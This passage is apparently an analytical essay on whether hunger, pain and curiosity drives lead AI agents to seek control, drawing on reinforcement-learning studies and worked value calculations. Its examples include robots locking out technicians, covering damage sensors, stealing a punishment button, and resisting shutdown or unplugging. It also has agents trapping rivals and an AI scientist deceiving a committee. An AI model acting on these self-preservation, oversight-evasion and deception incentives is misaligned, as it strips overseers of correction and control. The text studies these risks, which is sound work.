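Turner has extended his theorems to satisficers, which accept any option that meets a threshold, so settling for "good enough" doesn't remove the tendency he describes either. Consider a satisficer in the building with one room on the left and three on the right, picking at random among the rooms worth at least 5. Across all the ways of assigning rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 to the rooms, it goes right three quarters of the time, as a maximiser does. As before, we can infer little from this count about a robot whose drive we know.

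### Simulated agents that compete for food

The simulations of homeostatic agents described so far don't test whether hunger leads to control over others, because no one in them could withhold food from the agent. Laurencon and colleagues put a single agent in a square containing two resources, and the four-legged robot could eat whatever it found.

Two older experiments at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did include rivals. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents to collect apples on a grid. Each apple earned 1 point and grew back after a delay. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earned no points, so an agent's only reason to do it was to have the apples to itself.

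The agents learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed a rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful. Agents with higher discount factors fired more, as we would expect from the socket example, because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. When apples were very abundant, even the patient agents didn't learn to attack, because they couldn't pick the apples fast enough for a rival to make any difference.

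Agents with larger neural networks also fired at rivals more often. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a hunting game where working together was the harder skill, larger networks made agents more cooperative. More capable learners therefore become better at whichever difficult skill earns rewards, whether that is aggression or cooperation.

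Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents in a shared orchard, where apples grew back faster when more apples remained nearby. If the agents picked every apple in a patch, none grew back there until the game restarted. Each agent could also fire a beam that removed a rival from the game for 25 steps but earned no points.

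At first the agents wandered at random, and the orchard stayed healthy. They soon found the beam useless and stopped firing it. After about 900 games they had become so good at harvesting that they destroyed the orchard in every game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had by wandering at random. Then they discovered that, when apples were scarce, removing a rival left more for themselves. Later they also fought when apples were more plentiful. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because the fights kept some agents out of the orchard and gave the apples time to grow back.

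In another version, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to keep the others out of a particular area and to harvest apples there without exhausting them. It moved around less than the others and collected more apples. Of these results, this is the closest to the robot with its own socket, because the agent secured its supply by controlling who else had access to it.

Nobody gave these agents a drive to dominate, so the experiments are evidence against LeCun's claim that machines will seek domination only if people build in the desire for it. The evidence is limited because the agents learned habits by trial and error, in small worlds where their designers had supplied a weapon and did not punish its use. The agents attacked other programs competing for the same apples, and had no opportunity to deceive or manipulate a person.

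Leibo's agents weren't hungry in the homeostatic sense either, because the thousandth apple earned them as much as the first. An agent with a set point should lose interest in fighting much sooner. If two agents each need 10 apples a day and the orchard grows 30, neither gains anything by removing the other, provided the supply is reliable. If the orchard grows only 15, they have the same reason to fight as Leibo's agents did. A set point therefore raises the level of scarcity needed to cause conflict, but doesn't rule conflict out.

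Newer work studies language models that must manage scarce energy and agents that can share food. Pihlakas and Sruthi Susan Kuriakose found that language models told to keep a quantity near a target sometimes drifted into maximising it, so we can't assume that an agent will respect a target just because it is stated.

### Hungry people

In *Hunger promotes acquisition of nonfood objects* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2015), Alison Jing Xu, Norbert Schwarz and Robert Wyer reported that hungry people acquired more things they couldn't eat. In one experiment, hungry participants took more binder clips, although hunger didn't make them like the clips any better. If the finding is sound, hunger can produce a general urge to acquire things. That goes beyond Byrnes's argument, in which a hungry agent wants things only because they help it get energy.

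Studies of related questions only partly support this, and none of them repeated the binder-clip experiment. *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach* (2014) reports that hungry participants saw both food and money as more rewarding, as measured by how large they thought the items were. But they also overestimated the size of a neutral object, which makes the measure hard to interpret. Hungry participants took no more risks for money than others, and they were better at resisting choices that offered a big immediate reward but were worse in the long run.

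*Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* (Skrynka and Vincent, 2019) found instead that hunger made people less patient. Hungry participants were much more inclined to take a smaller amount of food soon over a larger amount later. The effect was about a quarter as strong for rewards other than food. The two results are hard to reconcile unless hunger affects how people learn from repeated gambles differently from how it affects a plain choice between a sooner and a later reward.

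A 2017 review, *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?*, links everyday hunger to impulsiveness, irritability and aggression. It interprets these as ways to prioritize finding, capturing and defending resources in the immediate future. This is closer to the behavior of the agents fighting over apples than to that of a robot planning months ahead. Severe starvation eventually makes people lethargic, which resembles the final decline in Hull's curve for hunger.

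If hunger also made the household robot impatient, it would discourage long-term plans. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the value of the socket from 5 units to 1, which is less than the robot would have to give up to secure it. The robot would therefore secure a socket when its battery was full but not when it was hungry. But in the designs discussed here, the discount factor is fixed, and hunger changes it only if an engineer builds in that effect. LeCun's robot also wouldn't have a general urge to acquire things. It would take binder clips only if its world model predicted that they would help it recharge.

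## Pain: whether avoiding harm leads to control over whatever could cause it

Unlike a hungry robot, which has to obtain something, a robot that avoids pain only needs certain things not to happen, and it can often manage that by moving away. Seymour (2019), in *Pain*, describes the core function of pain as directing behaviour away from harm, both immediately and in the long run. Anyone who thinks pain gives an agent a reason to seek control therefore has to explain why the agent wouldn't just keep its distance.

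### How engineers build aversion into a robot

The simplest method is a negative reward. Suppose the delivery robot loses 10 points if it falls down a stairwell, a fall ends the trip, and nothing else affects its score. Most learning systems of this kind rate each place by the best action available there. The robot can always step back from the tile beside the stairs, so that tile's value is 0, the same as a tile at the far end of the building. The robot has learned not to step off the edge, but its estimates don't mark the area around the stairs as dangerous.

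Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, proposed learning punishment separately from reward. Their algorithm, MaxPain, makes best-case predictions of reward and worst-case predictions of punishment, then weighs the two together to choose an action. The worst thing the robot can do on the tile beside the stairs is step off, so that tile's punishment value is −10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next tile back has a value of −9 and the one behind it −8.1, which gives the robot a warning that weakens with distance from the stairs.

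Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain on a simple grid and on a version of the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They report that MaxPain learned substantially better early in training and behaved much more safely while exploring.

Later simulations show how this changes an agent's routes. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (Wang and Uchibe, 2024) found that punishment spread through an agent's estimates under worst-case learning but not under best-case learning. A follow-up, *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026), trained one agent only to reach a goal and another only to avoid collisions. The goal-seeking agent took shortcuts, while the collision-avoiding agent learned low values for the areas around obstacles, which acted as safety zones. When the collision-avoiding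 agent's policy influenced the goal-seeking agent more strongly, the goal-seeking agent took more cautious routes. The follow-up also tested a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes, where it earned 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for each collision. A standard learner with a single value function took the longest routes and collided most often.

Engineers can also train a robot to predict harm, which works somewhat like fear. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), a neural network learns to recognise states that come within a set number of steps before a catastrophe. The training procedure subtracts the network's danger estimate, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the value the agent would otherwise learn. If the set number is five, the delivery robot may come to avoid the last five tiles before the stairs. The agent in *Avoiding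 Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) instead estimates its fear by recalling earlier interactions. (Language models are a separate case, because researchers have described pain penalties to them in words, or looked for distress-like representations inside them.)

Aversion can make a robot too cautious to be useful. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes robots that were penalized for hitting objects hard, a penalty it calls an intrinsic pain signal. The penalty discouraged the robots from touching things, which is partly why the researchers also rewarded curiosity about the penalty itself. When the penalty allowed harder contact, the robots learned the task more easily but used more force on average.

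Caution also limits what an agent can learn. Wang and Uchibe had to store painful experiences separately because an agent that avoids pain collects too few examples of it to learn from. Similarly, a delivery robot that never goes near the stairwell won't discover that someone has put a gate across it.

All the navigating robots dealt with harm by keeping away from it, because they couldn't remove walls. We therefore can't tell from their behaviour whether they would have taken control of a danger if they could. MaxPain's worst case also covers only the robot's own mistakes. It rates the tile by what happens if the robot steps off the edge, and gives no special weight to the chance that a caretaker pushes the robot. An agent that assumed the worst about people would have more reason to control them.

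### Why an agent in pain might prefer to be switched off

Besides keeping away from whatever could hurt it or controlling it, a robot could avoid pain by being switched off. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) worked out when an ideal agent would choose to be off. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of a reinforcement learner that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, and a related agent that knows its environment from the start. No real computer could run AIXI, and the researchers caution that agents people can build may behave differently.

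"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" defines death as the point after which an agent observes nothing and does nothing. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1, and the paper interprets the shortfall as the chance of dying. For example, if AIXI assigns a probability of 60 per cent to seeing a green lamp, 30 per cent to seeing a red lamp and zero to seeing anything else, the remaining 10 per cent is the probability that it dies.

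The agent calculates the value of an action by adding up the rewards that could follow, each weighted by its probability. No rewards follow death, so it adds 0 to the sum. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent therefore behaves exactly as if death were a state with a reward of 0 forever, even though nobody programmed that number.

The sign of the rewards therefore determines whether the agent tries to survive. Suppose the agent knows its environment and can choose an action that leads to certain death. If its rewards are never negative and it can still expect some positive reward, living is worth more than 0, so it avoids the action. If all its rewards are negative, living is worth less than 0, so it takes the action at the first opportunity.

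This is unusual, because subtracting the same number from every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, as in Turner and colleagues' model. If the delivery robot earns between 0 and 1 point at each step, subtracting 1 from each of those rewards preserves the ranking of the plans in which it survives. But death stays at 0, so it changes from the worst outcome to the best.

An agent's choice of whether to stay alive can also depend on what it expects after death. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) suggests that AIXI would probably kill itself if its upbringing had led it to expect the maximum reward forever after death, and probably wouldn't if it expected the minimum.

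These results count against the idea that every capable agent will try to stay alive. They also matter for LeCun's agent, which can't do better than being off if its discomfort can't fall below zero and its planner scores the off state as zero. But if its curiosity can push the total below zero, it can do better by staying on.

Martin and colleagues suggest that engineers might make an agent safer by giving it a preference for death. Such an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself until it threatened people. But they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too. If the caretaker kept switching the robot back on, it would have a reason to hide the key from him or to do something alarming enough to make him destroy it.

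They also prove that AIXI becomes more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a risk, because it can never learn from its own death. Suppose a robot starts out thinking it equally likely that a lift is safe and that the lift has a one in ten chance of destroying it on each ride. After surviving ten rides, it should put the chance that the lift is dangerous at only about 26 per cent. If the dangerous kind of lift also gave painful jolts, the robot could detect the danger while it could still act. Pain therefore gives an agent a motive to avoid harm and also helps it learn what it would need to control to do so.

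### What makes control the best choice

Suppose the robot works beside a boiler, and the heat causes it 1 unit of pain at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, enduring this forever has a value of −1/(1 − 0.9), or −10. Closing the boiler's valve would stop the pain but carries a one-time penalty of 3, so its value is −3. Shutting itself off has a value of 0, so the robot should do that if pain is all that counts.

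Now suppose it also earns 1 point at every step for useful work, and can keep working whether or not the boiler is on.

| What the robot does | Value with pain only | Value with pain and useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Endures the heat | −10 | 0 |
| Shuts itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Closes the valve | −3 | 7 |

The work makes control the best choice. If w is the reward for work at each step, p is the pain and k is the cost of closing the valve, the robot should close it when both of these hold:

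p/(1 − γ) > k  and  w/(1 − γ) > k

The first condition makes closing the valve better than enduring the heat, and the second makes it better than shutting down. With k = 3 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the pain and the reward for work must each exceed 0.3 units a step. With γ = 0.99 the threshold falls to 0.03, so even a small reward for work would give a patient robot reason to stay on. People usually build robots to do something and reward them for doing it, so most useful robots would meet the second condition.

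A robot that can't shut itself off has a reason to take control even if it has no work to do. Leaving the valve open scores −10 and closing it scores −3, so the robot closes it. Pain can therefore lead to control either because the agent has a reason to keep running or because it can't shut itself off.

The calculation also leaves out anyone who depends on the boiler. If the boiler heats the offices upstairs, closing the valve makes the people there cold, even though none of them has threatened the robot.

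### Agents that avoid surprise

Some experiments have given agents both a persistent source of discomfort and the means to remove it, although the discomfort was surprise and not pain. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to prefer familiar situations. The agent keeps an estimate, p, of how likely it is to be in each state, based on what it has seen so far in the current game. Its reward for entering a state s is

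r = log p(s)

A state with an estimated probability of one half has a reward of about −0.7, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a reward of about −4.6. The agent doesn't receive any points for playing the game well.

In Tetris, the board fills up with ever-changing piles of blocks unless the player clears rows. The agents learned to clear rows, which kept the board looking much the same, and eventually played without losing, as well as an agent trained specifically to avoid losing. Agents also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents rewarded for novelty did worse at all of these tasks. The humanoid rewarded for novelty, for example, jumped off the cliff.

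The agents could also accept surprise now to have less of it later. In a haunted-house game, they searched for doors, which moved between games, to reach a room their pursuers couldn't enter. They learned to do this only when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for exploring. This is the same kind of trade-off as giving up 3 units to be rid of the boiler's heat, although the agents escaped their pursuers without controlling them.

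The method needs a world that becomes disorderly by itself. If nothing happens unless the agent acts, the agent can avoid surprise by doing almost nothing. Berseth and colleagues expected the method to perform poorly on most Atari games for this reason. The agent's behaviour also depends on which features of the world are included in the state. If the state includes only what the agent can currently see, the agent can avoid surprise by looking away.

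In *Information is Power* (2021), Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues tested agents with a limited view. One environment had an empty room and a busy room, which held five moving particles in the larger version. The agent could see only a small area around itself and could permanently stop any particle within view. An agent trained with SMiRL often hid in the empty room, where nothing surprising happened.

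Rhinehart and colleagues then trained agents to keep their whole picture of the world stable, including the parts they couldn't see. A particle moving in the next room still makes such an agent uncertain, so hiding from it doesn't help as stopping it would. The agents learned to find the particles and stop them. In a Doom arena they turned around and shot approaching monsters, and in a three-dimensional room they froze a bouncing box. They received no reward for any of these actions, and came close to expert performance in several environments.

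Other rewards didn't lead to the same behaviour. Agents rewarded only for gaining information found the moving objects and watched them, but generally left them alone. Agents trained to increase their empowerment, meaning their influence over what they later observe, didn't take control of the objects either. Agents rewarded for both stability and information tended to trap the box against a wall, where it kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the remaining movement earned these agents extra reward.

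This is further evidence that an agent can learn to control its surroundings without a drive to dominate. But the researchers made this easier by picking environments with objects the agent could affect and giving it a direct way to stop or shoot them. They also needed a separate exploring agent to collect data, because an agent has no reason to control something missing from its model of the world.

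The agents' main reward was never above zero, and they also couldn't quit, because each game lasted a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 500. This put them in the same position as the robot that can't shut itself off. Martin and colleagues' reasoning suggests that they should have ended a game early if they could have done so for a score of 0.

Surprise, like pain, makes some states bad for the agent and gives it a reason to act in advance. The resemblance is closest when the harm is unpredictable, as with the fireballs. But a harm that arrives regularly stops being surprising, whereas a robot with a damage sensor would have as much reason to avoid the hundredth blow as the first. An agent that avoids surprise also has a reason to interfere with harmless things. Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that builds a fence around a wandering goat so that it always knows where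 the goat is. A robot that only avoided pain would leave the goat alone unless it expected the goat to hurt it. The experiments therefore probably overstate how many things a pain-avoiding agent would try to control.

Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with this motive would probably learn to trap or disable one another. They add that such a robot might trap or destroy living things, unless it estimated that cooperation would reduce its uncertainty more. Their experiments included no living things, so this second claim is a prediction.

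A milder case comes from electricity management. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added a small reward for familiarity to an agent's usual energy reward, and energy use in the simulation became steadier. In a real system, energy use depends on what people do, so an agent could earn more of the familiarity reward by making people's behaviour more regular, which customers might not want even if the electricity company did.

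### When the harm comes from people

A technician visits the delivery robot one day in ten, and opening its casing causes 5 units of pain. This averages 0.5 units a day, or 5 in total at a daily discount factor of 0.9. The robot's work is worth 1 point a day, or 10 in total, so letting the technician in leaves 5. Locking him out would subtract 3 points once and leave 7, so on these figures the robot should lock the door.

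The answer changes if the robot needs the repairs. Suppose that without them it has a 10 per cent chance each day of breaking down permanently, and that being broken counts as 0. Its future work is then worth only about 5.3 points, and locking the technician out is worth about 2.3 points. A robot that understands what repairs are for will let him in, but one that has only learned to associate him with pain may still lock the door.

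The robot could do better still by covering its damage sensor during the repairs. If covering it subtracts 1 unit from the plan's value, the plan is worth 9, because the robot gets the repairs without the pain. Engineers could build this in by having the signal turn off during maintenance. But if the robot can cover the sensor at any time, it can also ignore real damage, and anyone who tries to uncover the sensor becomes a source of pain.

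People might also use pain deliberately, to enforce rules. Suppose the caretaker has a button that hurts the robot whenever it blocks the charger. If obeying reduces the robot's earnings by 0.2 points a day, it loses 2 points in total. Stealing the button costs 3, so the robot should obey. A stricter rule that loses it 0.5 points a day, or 5 in total, makes stealing the button worthwhile. In general, obedience is cheaper when

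daily loss from obeying < k(1 − γ)

where k is now the cost of stealing the button. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot will put up with a loss of up to 0.3 points a day, but at 0.99 it will accept only 0.03. Discipline through pain therefore works worst on the robots that plan furthest ahead, unless the button is very well guarded. Hutter raises a similar possibility for an AIXI robot whose reward combines its battery level and physical condition with rewards and punishments from teachers. The behaviours he considers include manipulating or threatening a teacher to get more reward.

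Retreat may be better for an agent than either obedience or control. Suppose the robot by the boiler loses 1 point by moving to another floor, where it earns 0.8 points a step without pain. Over ten steps, moving is worth −1 + 8, or 7, the same as closing the valve, so the robot should move if it can do more than 80 per cent of its work elsewhere. Retreat works here because the boiler can't follow the robot, and it worked in the haunted house because the pursuers couldn't enter the safe room. People can follow a robot and can usually unlock the doors. A robot can be sure of escaping them only if it can keep them out, which already gives it some control over them.

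Hunger also makes retreat harder. A robot that locks itself in a cupboard is safe from technicians, but its battery is running down and the charger is where the people are. Unless it can rely on people to charge it without hurting it, it has a reason to want a charger that nobody else can reach.

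## Curiosity: whether wanting novelty leads to wanting control

A robot may escape pain by locking itself in a cupboard, but if it is also curious, it will soon run out of new things to look at. Byrnes argued that curiosity would lead an agent to seek control, because people will eventually run out of interesting things for it to do. Whether he is right depends partly on how engineers turn novelty into a reward.

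### How engineers reward novelty

The simplest method is to count visits. If the delivery robot has entered a room n times, its bonus might be 1/√n, which is 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth. Counting works badly for a robot with a camera because it almost never sees exactly the same image twice.

Many curious agents are therefore rewarded for wrong predictions. The agent trains a neural network, f, to predict what it will observe after each action, and the reward is the size of the error:

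reward = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current observation, a is the action, and φ(x′) is the next observation summarised as a list of numbers. The bars denote the distance between the prediction and that summary. After opening the same door a hundred times, the robot can predict what is behind it, so opening it again gives it almost no reward.

Some errors never go away, because chance causes them. A television showing static is as unpredictable on the thousandth day as on the first, so this reward can keep an agent in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed solution was to reward learning progress, which is the improvement in the agent's predictions:

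reward = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose the robot's error in a storeroom starts at 10 and falls to 0 as it learns what is there. The robot earns 10 points in total from the storeroom, however many visits that takes. It earns nothing from watching the television, because its error on the television never falls. Like the reward in Keramati and Gutkin's model of hunger, this reward depends on a change, so the robot can't earn more from any one thing than its error at the start.

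Learning progress takes a lot of computing to measure. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a cheaper alternative. A network with fixed random weights, g, converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network, ĝ, learns to copy its output:

reward = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

The fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the agent isn't trying to predict a random event. The copy errs mostly on observations unlike those it has trained on, so its error is a rough measure of novelty.

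### What curious agents did in 2018

Earlier that year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, and rewarded them only for prediction error (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018). Agents using one method of summarising the screen still scored higher than randomly acting agents in three quarters of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict. An agent playing Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels.

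Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers use new things to guide players, so a curious agent tends to do what the designer intended. In some games where the score had little to do with novelty, the agent did worse than random play. These scores therefore don't show that curiosity would lead an agent to do anything useful in an office.

The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, where they had little new to discover. Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that a game was over, so death had no other consequence. Permanent shutdown is different because nothing follows it. By Martin and colleagues' reasoning, an agent whose rewards are never negative will avoid permanent shutdown as long as it expects some further novelty. Curiosity can therefore give an agent a reason to stay on, but this reason weakens as the agent runs out of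 things to discover.

To test the noisy-TV problem, the researchers put a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent earned a point for reaching the last room, in addition to its curiosity reward. The television slowed learning drastically, but some agents eventually reached the last room consistently.

Even an agent that only stares at a television has something to protect. Suppose watching static is worth 1 unit a day to the delivery robot, and its daily discount factor is 0.99. Watching forever is then worth 100 units. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that the caretaker unplugs the television for good, the value falls to about 50. A robot that could plan would therefore have a reason to stop him, provided it gave up less than 50 units by doing so. Its position would be much like that of a hungry robot with one charger.

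Agents trained with random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of locked rooms and deadly obstacles, found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms without being rewarded for points. When points were rewarded too, the best agent often found 22. Unexpectedly, once agents had collected all the points they reliably could, they often kept exposing themselves to danger, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Curiosity can thus work against pain, as it did for the novelty-seeking humanoid that jumped off a cliff.

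In the same game, curious agents rarely saved the keys they would need later. The level has six locked doors and four keys, each usable once. To finish, a player must keep two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on doors that are easier to find. The novelty behind the distant doors gave the agents too little incentive to do this. This is evidence against the idea that curiosity automatically leads to hoarding. It is weaker evidence about LeCun's agent, which would plan with a model of the world, whereas these agents learned by trial and error.

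### Novelty runs out

When a robot gets hungry again, it can go back to the same charger. But a room it explored yesterday is less interesting today, so rooms it has already seen won't satisfy its curiosity, however many there are.

| What earns the reward | In a room the robot knows well | In front of a television showing static |
|---|---|---|
| Few previous visits | Fades | Lasts if each picture counts as new |
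| Prediction error | Fades if the room is predictable | Lasts |
| Error in copying a random network | Fades | Designed to fade |
| Learning progress | Fades | Almost nothing once the agent stops improving |

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this fading of the reward as a serious drawback of copying a random network, because the agent eventually loses its incentive to explore. The fading might help limit power-seeking, but a reward that fades in one place can also make other places more attractive to the agent.

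Suppose the robot's office has 20 unexplored rooms and the building next door has another 20. The robot can explore one room a day, and each new room is worth 1 unit. Its daily discount factor is 0.9, and stealing a card for the other building takes 3 units of effort. On the first day, the rooms next door are worth about 1.1 units, less than the effort of stealing the card, because the robot won't need them for 20 days. Once it has explored the whole office, they are worth about 8.8 units, so it steals the card.

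A curious robot's reason to go somewhere else grows as its surroundings become familiar, and grows again in each new building, while a hungry robot's reason to control the charger stays much the same from month to month. This supports Byrnes's argument that curiosity can lead to control even when nobody mistreats the agent. However, the robot needs the card only because someone has locked the other building. If new rooms are open to it, or people keep bringing it new things, it can satisfy its curiosity without controlling anybody.

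### Curiosity bonuses in language models

Researchers have recently begun to add curiosity bonuses to the training of language models, where what counts as new is usually an unfamiliar answer or line of reasoning. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a small model on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The model earned a bonus, B, for answers that it had considered unlikely:

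B = −(1/T) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T]

T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, and each p is the probability the model gave to one of them. The full reward limits the bonus:

reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ caps it and ω sets its weight. If a correct answer earns 1 point, κ is 4 and ω is 1, the bonus can't exceed a quarter of a point. Without a cap, the model might learn to write strange answers instead of correct ones.

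The model's average score on four sets of problems was 9.2 per cent before this kind of training, 48.2 per cent after ordinary training and 50.6 per cent with the bonus. The bonus helped only when Dai and colleagues reduced it over time, and a constant bonus left the average at 48.2 per cent. The best schedule kept the bonus high at first and then removed it. In a second method, the model estimated the value of its partial answers in several ways and earned a bonus when the estimates disagreed. That bonus shrank by itself as the model saw more similar answers.

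Other researchers define novelty differently. Some reward unlikely tokens, which a model can exploit by writing incoherently. Others look at a whole chain of reasoning. *ExTra* (2026) uses a program to convert the sentences in each answer into lists of numbers, then measures how far apart the answers are. Dai and colleagues had tried counting answers with similar lists, but most answers ended up in the same few groups, so the counts were little help in identifying new reasoning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning on language models, found no study that compares the methods on a shared benchmark.

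The same signal can also make a model more cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses it to steer a language model away from unfamiliar answers, so that the model is less likely to exploit flaws in the reward.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether curiosity leads to control, because a model that solves mathematics problems finds novelty in its own text, which nobody can withhold, and its task ends when it gives an answer. They are more useful as evidence that engineers can limit curiosity. If Dai and colleagues' cap applied to the delivery robot at every step, a trip that earned nothing for the task would earn no curiosity bonus either, so curiosity alone wouldn't give the robot a reason to steal the card for the building next door.

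### Measuring control in bits

Wanting novelty is different from wanting influence. Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, describe the two as opposite flows of information. A curious agent draws information from its environment, whereas an agent seeking empowerment wants its actions to determine what happens there. The standard definition of empowerment, from 2005, is:

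Empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is a sequence of actions that starts in state s, and S′ is the state the agent observes afterwards. The mutual information, I, measures in bits how much one can learn about A from S′. The formula takes the highest value of I over all the ways of choosing actions at random. Communication engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, which here runs from the agent's actions to its later observations.

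If the robot can reliably reach any of four rooms, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a locked cell where its actions change nothing, its empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if the robot can choose among four doors but ends up in a random room whichever one it picks. That building would keep surprising a curious robot but give it no control. Similarly, television static can produce large prediction errors forever, but the robot's only control over it may be an on/off switch, which gives 1 bit of empowerment.

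Rewarding an agent for empowerment gives it a direct reason to control people. If the caretaker locks two of the four doors, the robot's empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1, and taking his key would restore it. If the robot's only options were to ask him for one of eight objects, its empowerment would be 3 bits if he always fetched the object and zero if he ignored the requests. The robot would therefore have a reason to make him obedient, even if it didn't want any of the objects.

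Curiosity can help an agent gain control by teaching it how the world works. Magrans de Abril and Kanai propose training a predictive model on a curious agent's exploration, then using the model to calculate another agent's empowerment. But the second agent needs its own reward before it will use this knowledge to gain control. Rhinehart and colleagues' information-seeking agents, for example, mostly watched. Their empowerment-seeking agents didn't take control either, so the definition of empowerment is a better guide to what an ideal agent would want than to what a trained one will do.

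### The argument that curiosity includes a desire for power

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that the connection is closer, because a very capable agent may seek power as part of its drive to reduce uncertainty, as well as to get more reward. Their argument starts from AIXI, the ideal reinforcement learner whose attitude to death Martin and colleagues studied. AIXI plans by considering every possible future, whereas Self-AIXI, a later theoretical agent, learns to predict its own actions from a weighted mixture of policies.

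Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the difference between this mixture, ζ, and the optimal policy, π\*. They write the difference as D(π\*‖ζ), which is 0 when the two policies are the same. Calculating empowerment exactly is usually impractical, so they use an estimate that depends on how well a model can infer the agent's actions from their results. They use Self-AIXI's mixture as this model, which gives:

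variational empowerment = empowerment − D(π\*‖ζ)

With several actions in a row, D is the total difference over all of them. Because D can't be negative, the estimate is never higher than the empowerment term on the right.

The next step uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts and learns so as to minimise a quantity called free energy. Hayashi and Takahashi rearrange its formula to give, approximately:

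free energy = prediction error − variational empowerment

An agent can therefore lower its free energy by predicting better, by increasing its variational empowerment, or by doing both. They use this to connect reducing uncertainty with keeping options open. As Self-AIXI learns, its mixture approaches the optimal policy and D approaches 0. They conclude that its variational empowerment reaches a maximum and that the ideal agent therefore also seeks empowerment.

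They illustrate this with a choice between two regions that offer the same short-term reward. The agent has many possible actions and partial knowledge in one region, and fewer actions and less information in the other. An agent that seeks empowerment prefers the first region because it has more control there. Hayashi and Takahashi extend the worry to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity. If reducing uncertainty includes keeping options open, an AI with the harmless-sounding goal of understanding the world would also want control over it.

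They state three idealised assumptions: the true environment is among the possibilities the agent considers, the agent has unlimited computing power and memory, and it can approximate empowerment. They report no experiments.

Even with these idealisations, the derivation doesn't show that the agent would move to a position with more power. Reducing D to 0 makes the estimate equal to the empowerment term, but it doesn't increase that term. A robot in a locked cell could learn to predict its own actions perfectly, and its estimate would then be 0 bits, which is correct. The derivation also assumes that the actions come from the optimal policy, whereas empowerment depends on everything the agent could do. If a robot nearly always takes the best of four doors, its usual behaviour shows very little of the control it has.

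Their example of the two regions doesn't separate curiosity from ordinary planning either. A robot that cares only about parcels could also prefer the region with more options, if it looks far enough ahead to use them. When they move on to the AI scientist, they also treat curiosity and empowerment as nearly the same, whereas Magrans de Abril and Kanai define them as separate rewards. A scientist can want to know what is in a sealed box without wanting to be able to do many different things with it.

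Byrnes's simpler argument is a better reason to worry about the AI scientist. Suppose it wants to use a telescope and a committee refuses. If it cares only about the answer and could deceive the committee without being caught, it has a reason to do so. This conclusion requires planning and an opportunity, but not active inference or a drive for empowerment.

### Whether people are worth preserving as a source of novelty

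A curious machine might have a reason to look after people, because they are hard to predict and keep inventing things. The two-player Pong experiment by Burda and colleagues is mildly encouraging. Curiosity was the reward on both sides, and the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's software. But one agent controlled both paddles, so the experiment can't show how a curious agent would treat an independent partner.

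Curiosity gives a robot a reason not to make people completely obedient. A caretaker who always does what the robot expects is useful for empowerment, but he produces no prediction errors, so the robot learns nothing from him. A robot rewarded for surprise would get more reward if he did something unexpected, but it could cause that itself by setting off the fire alarm at night. A robot rewarded for learning progress might repeat the alarm until it could predict how everyone reacted, and then lose interest in them.

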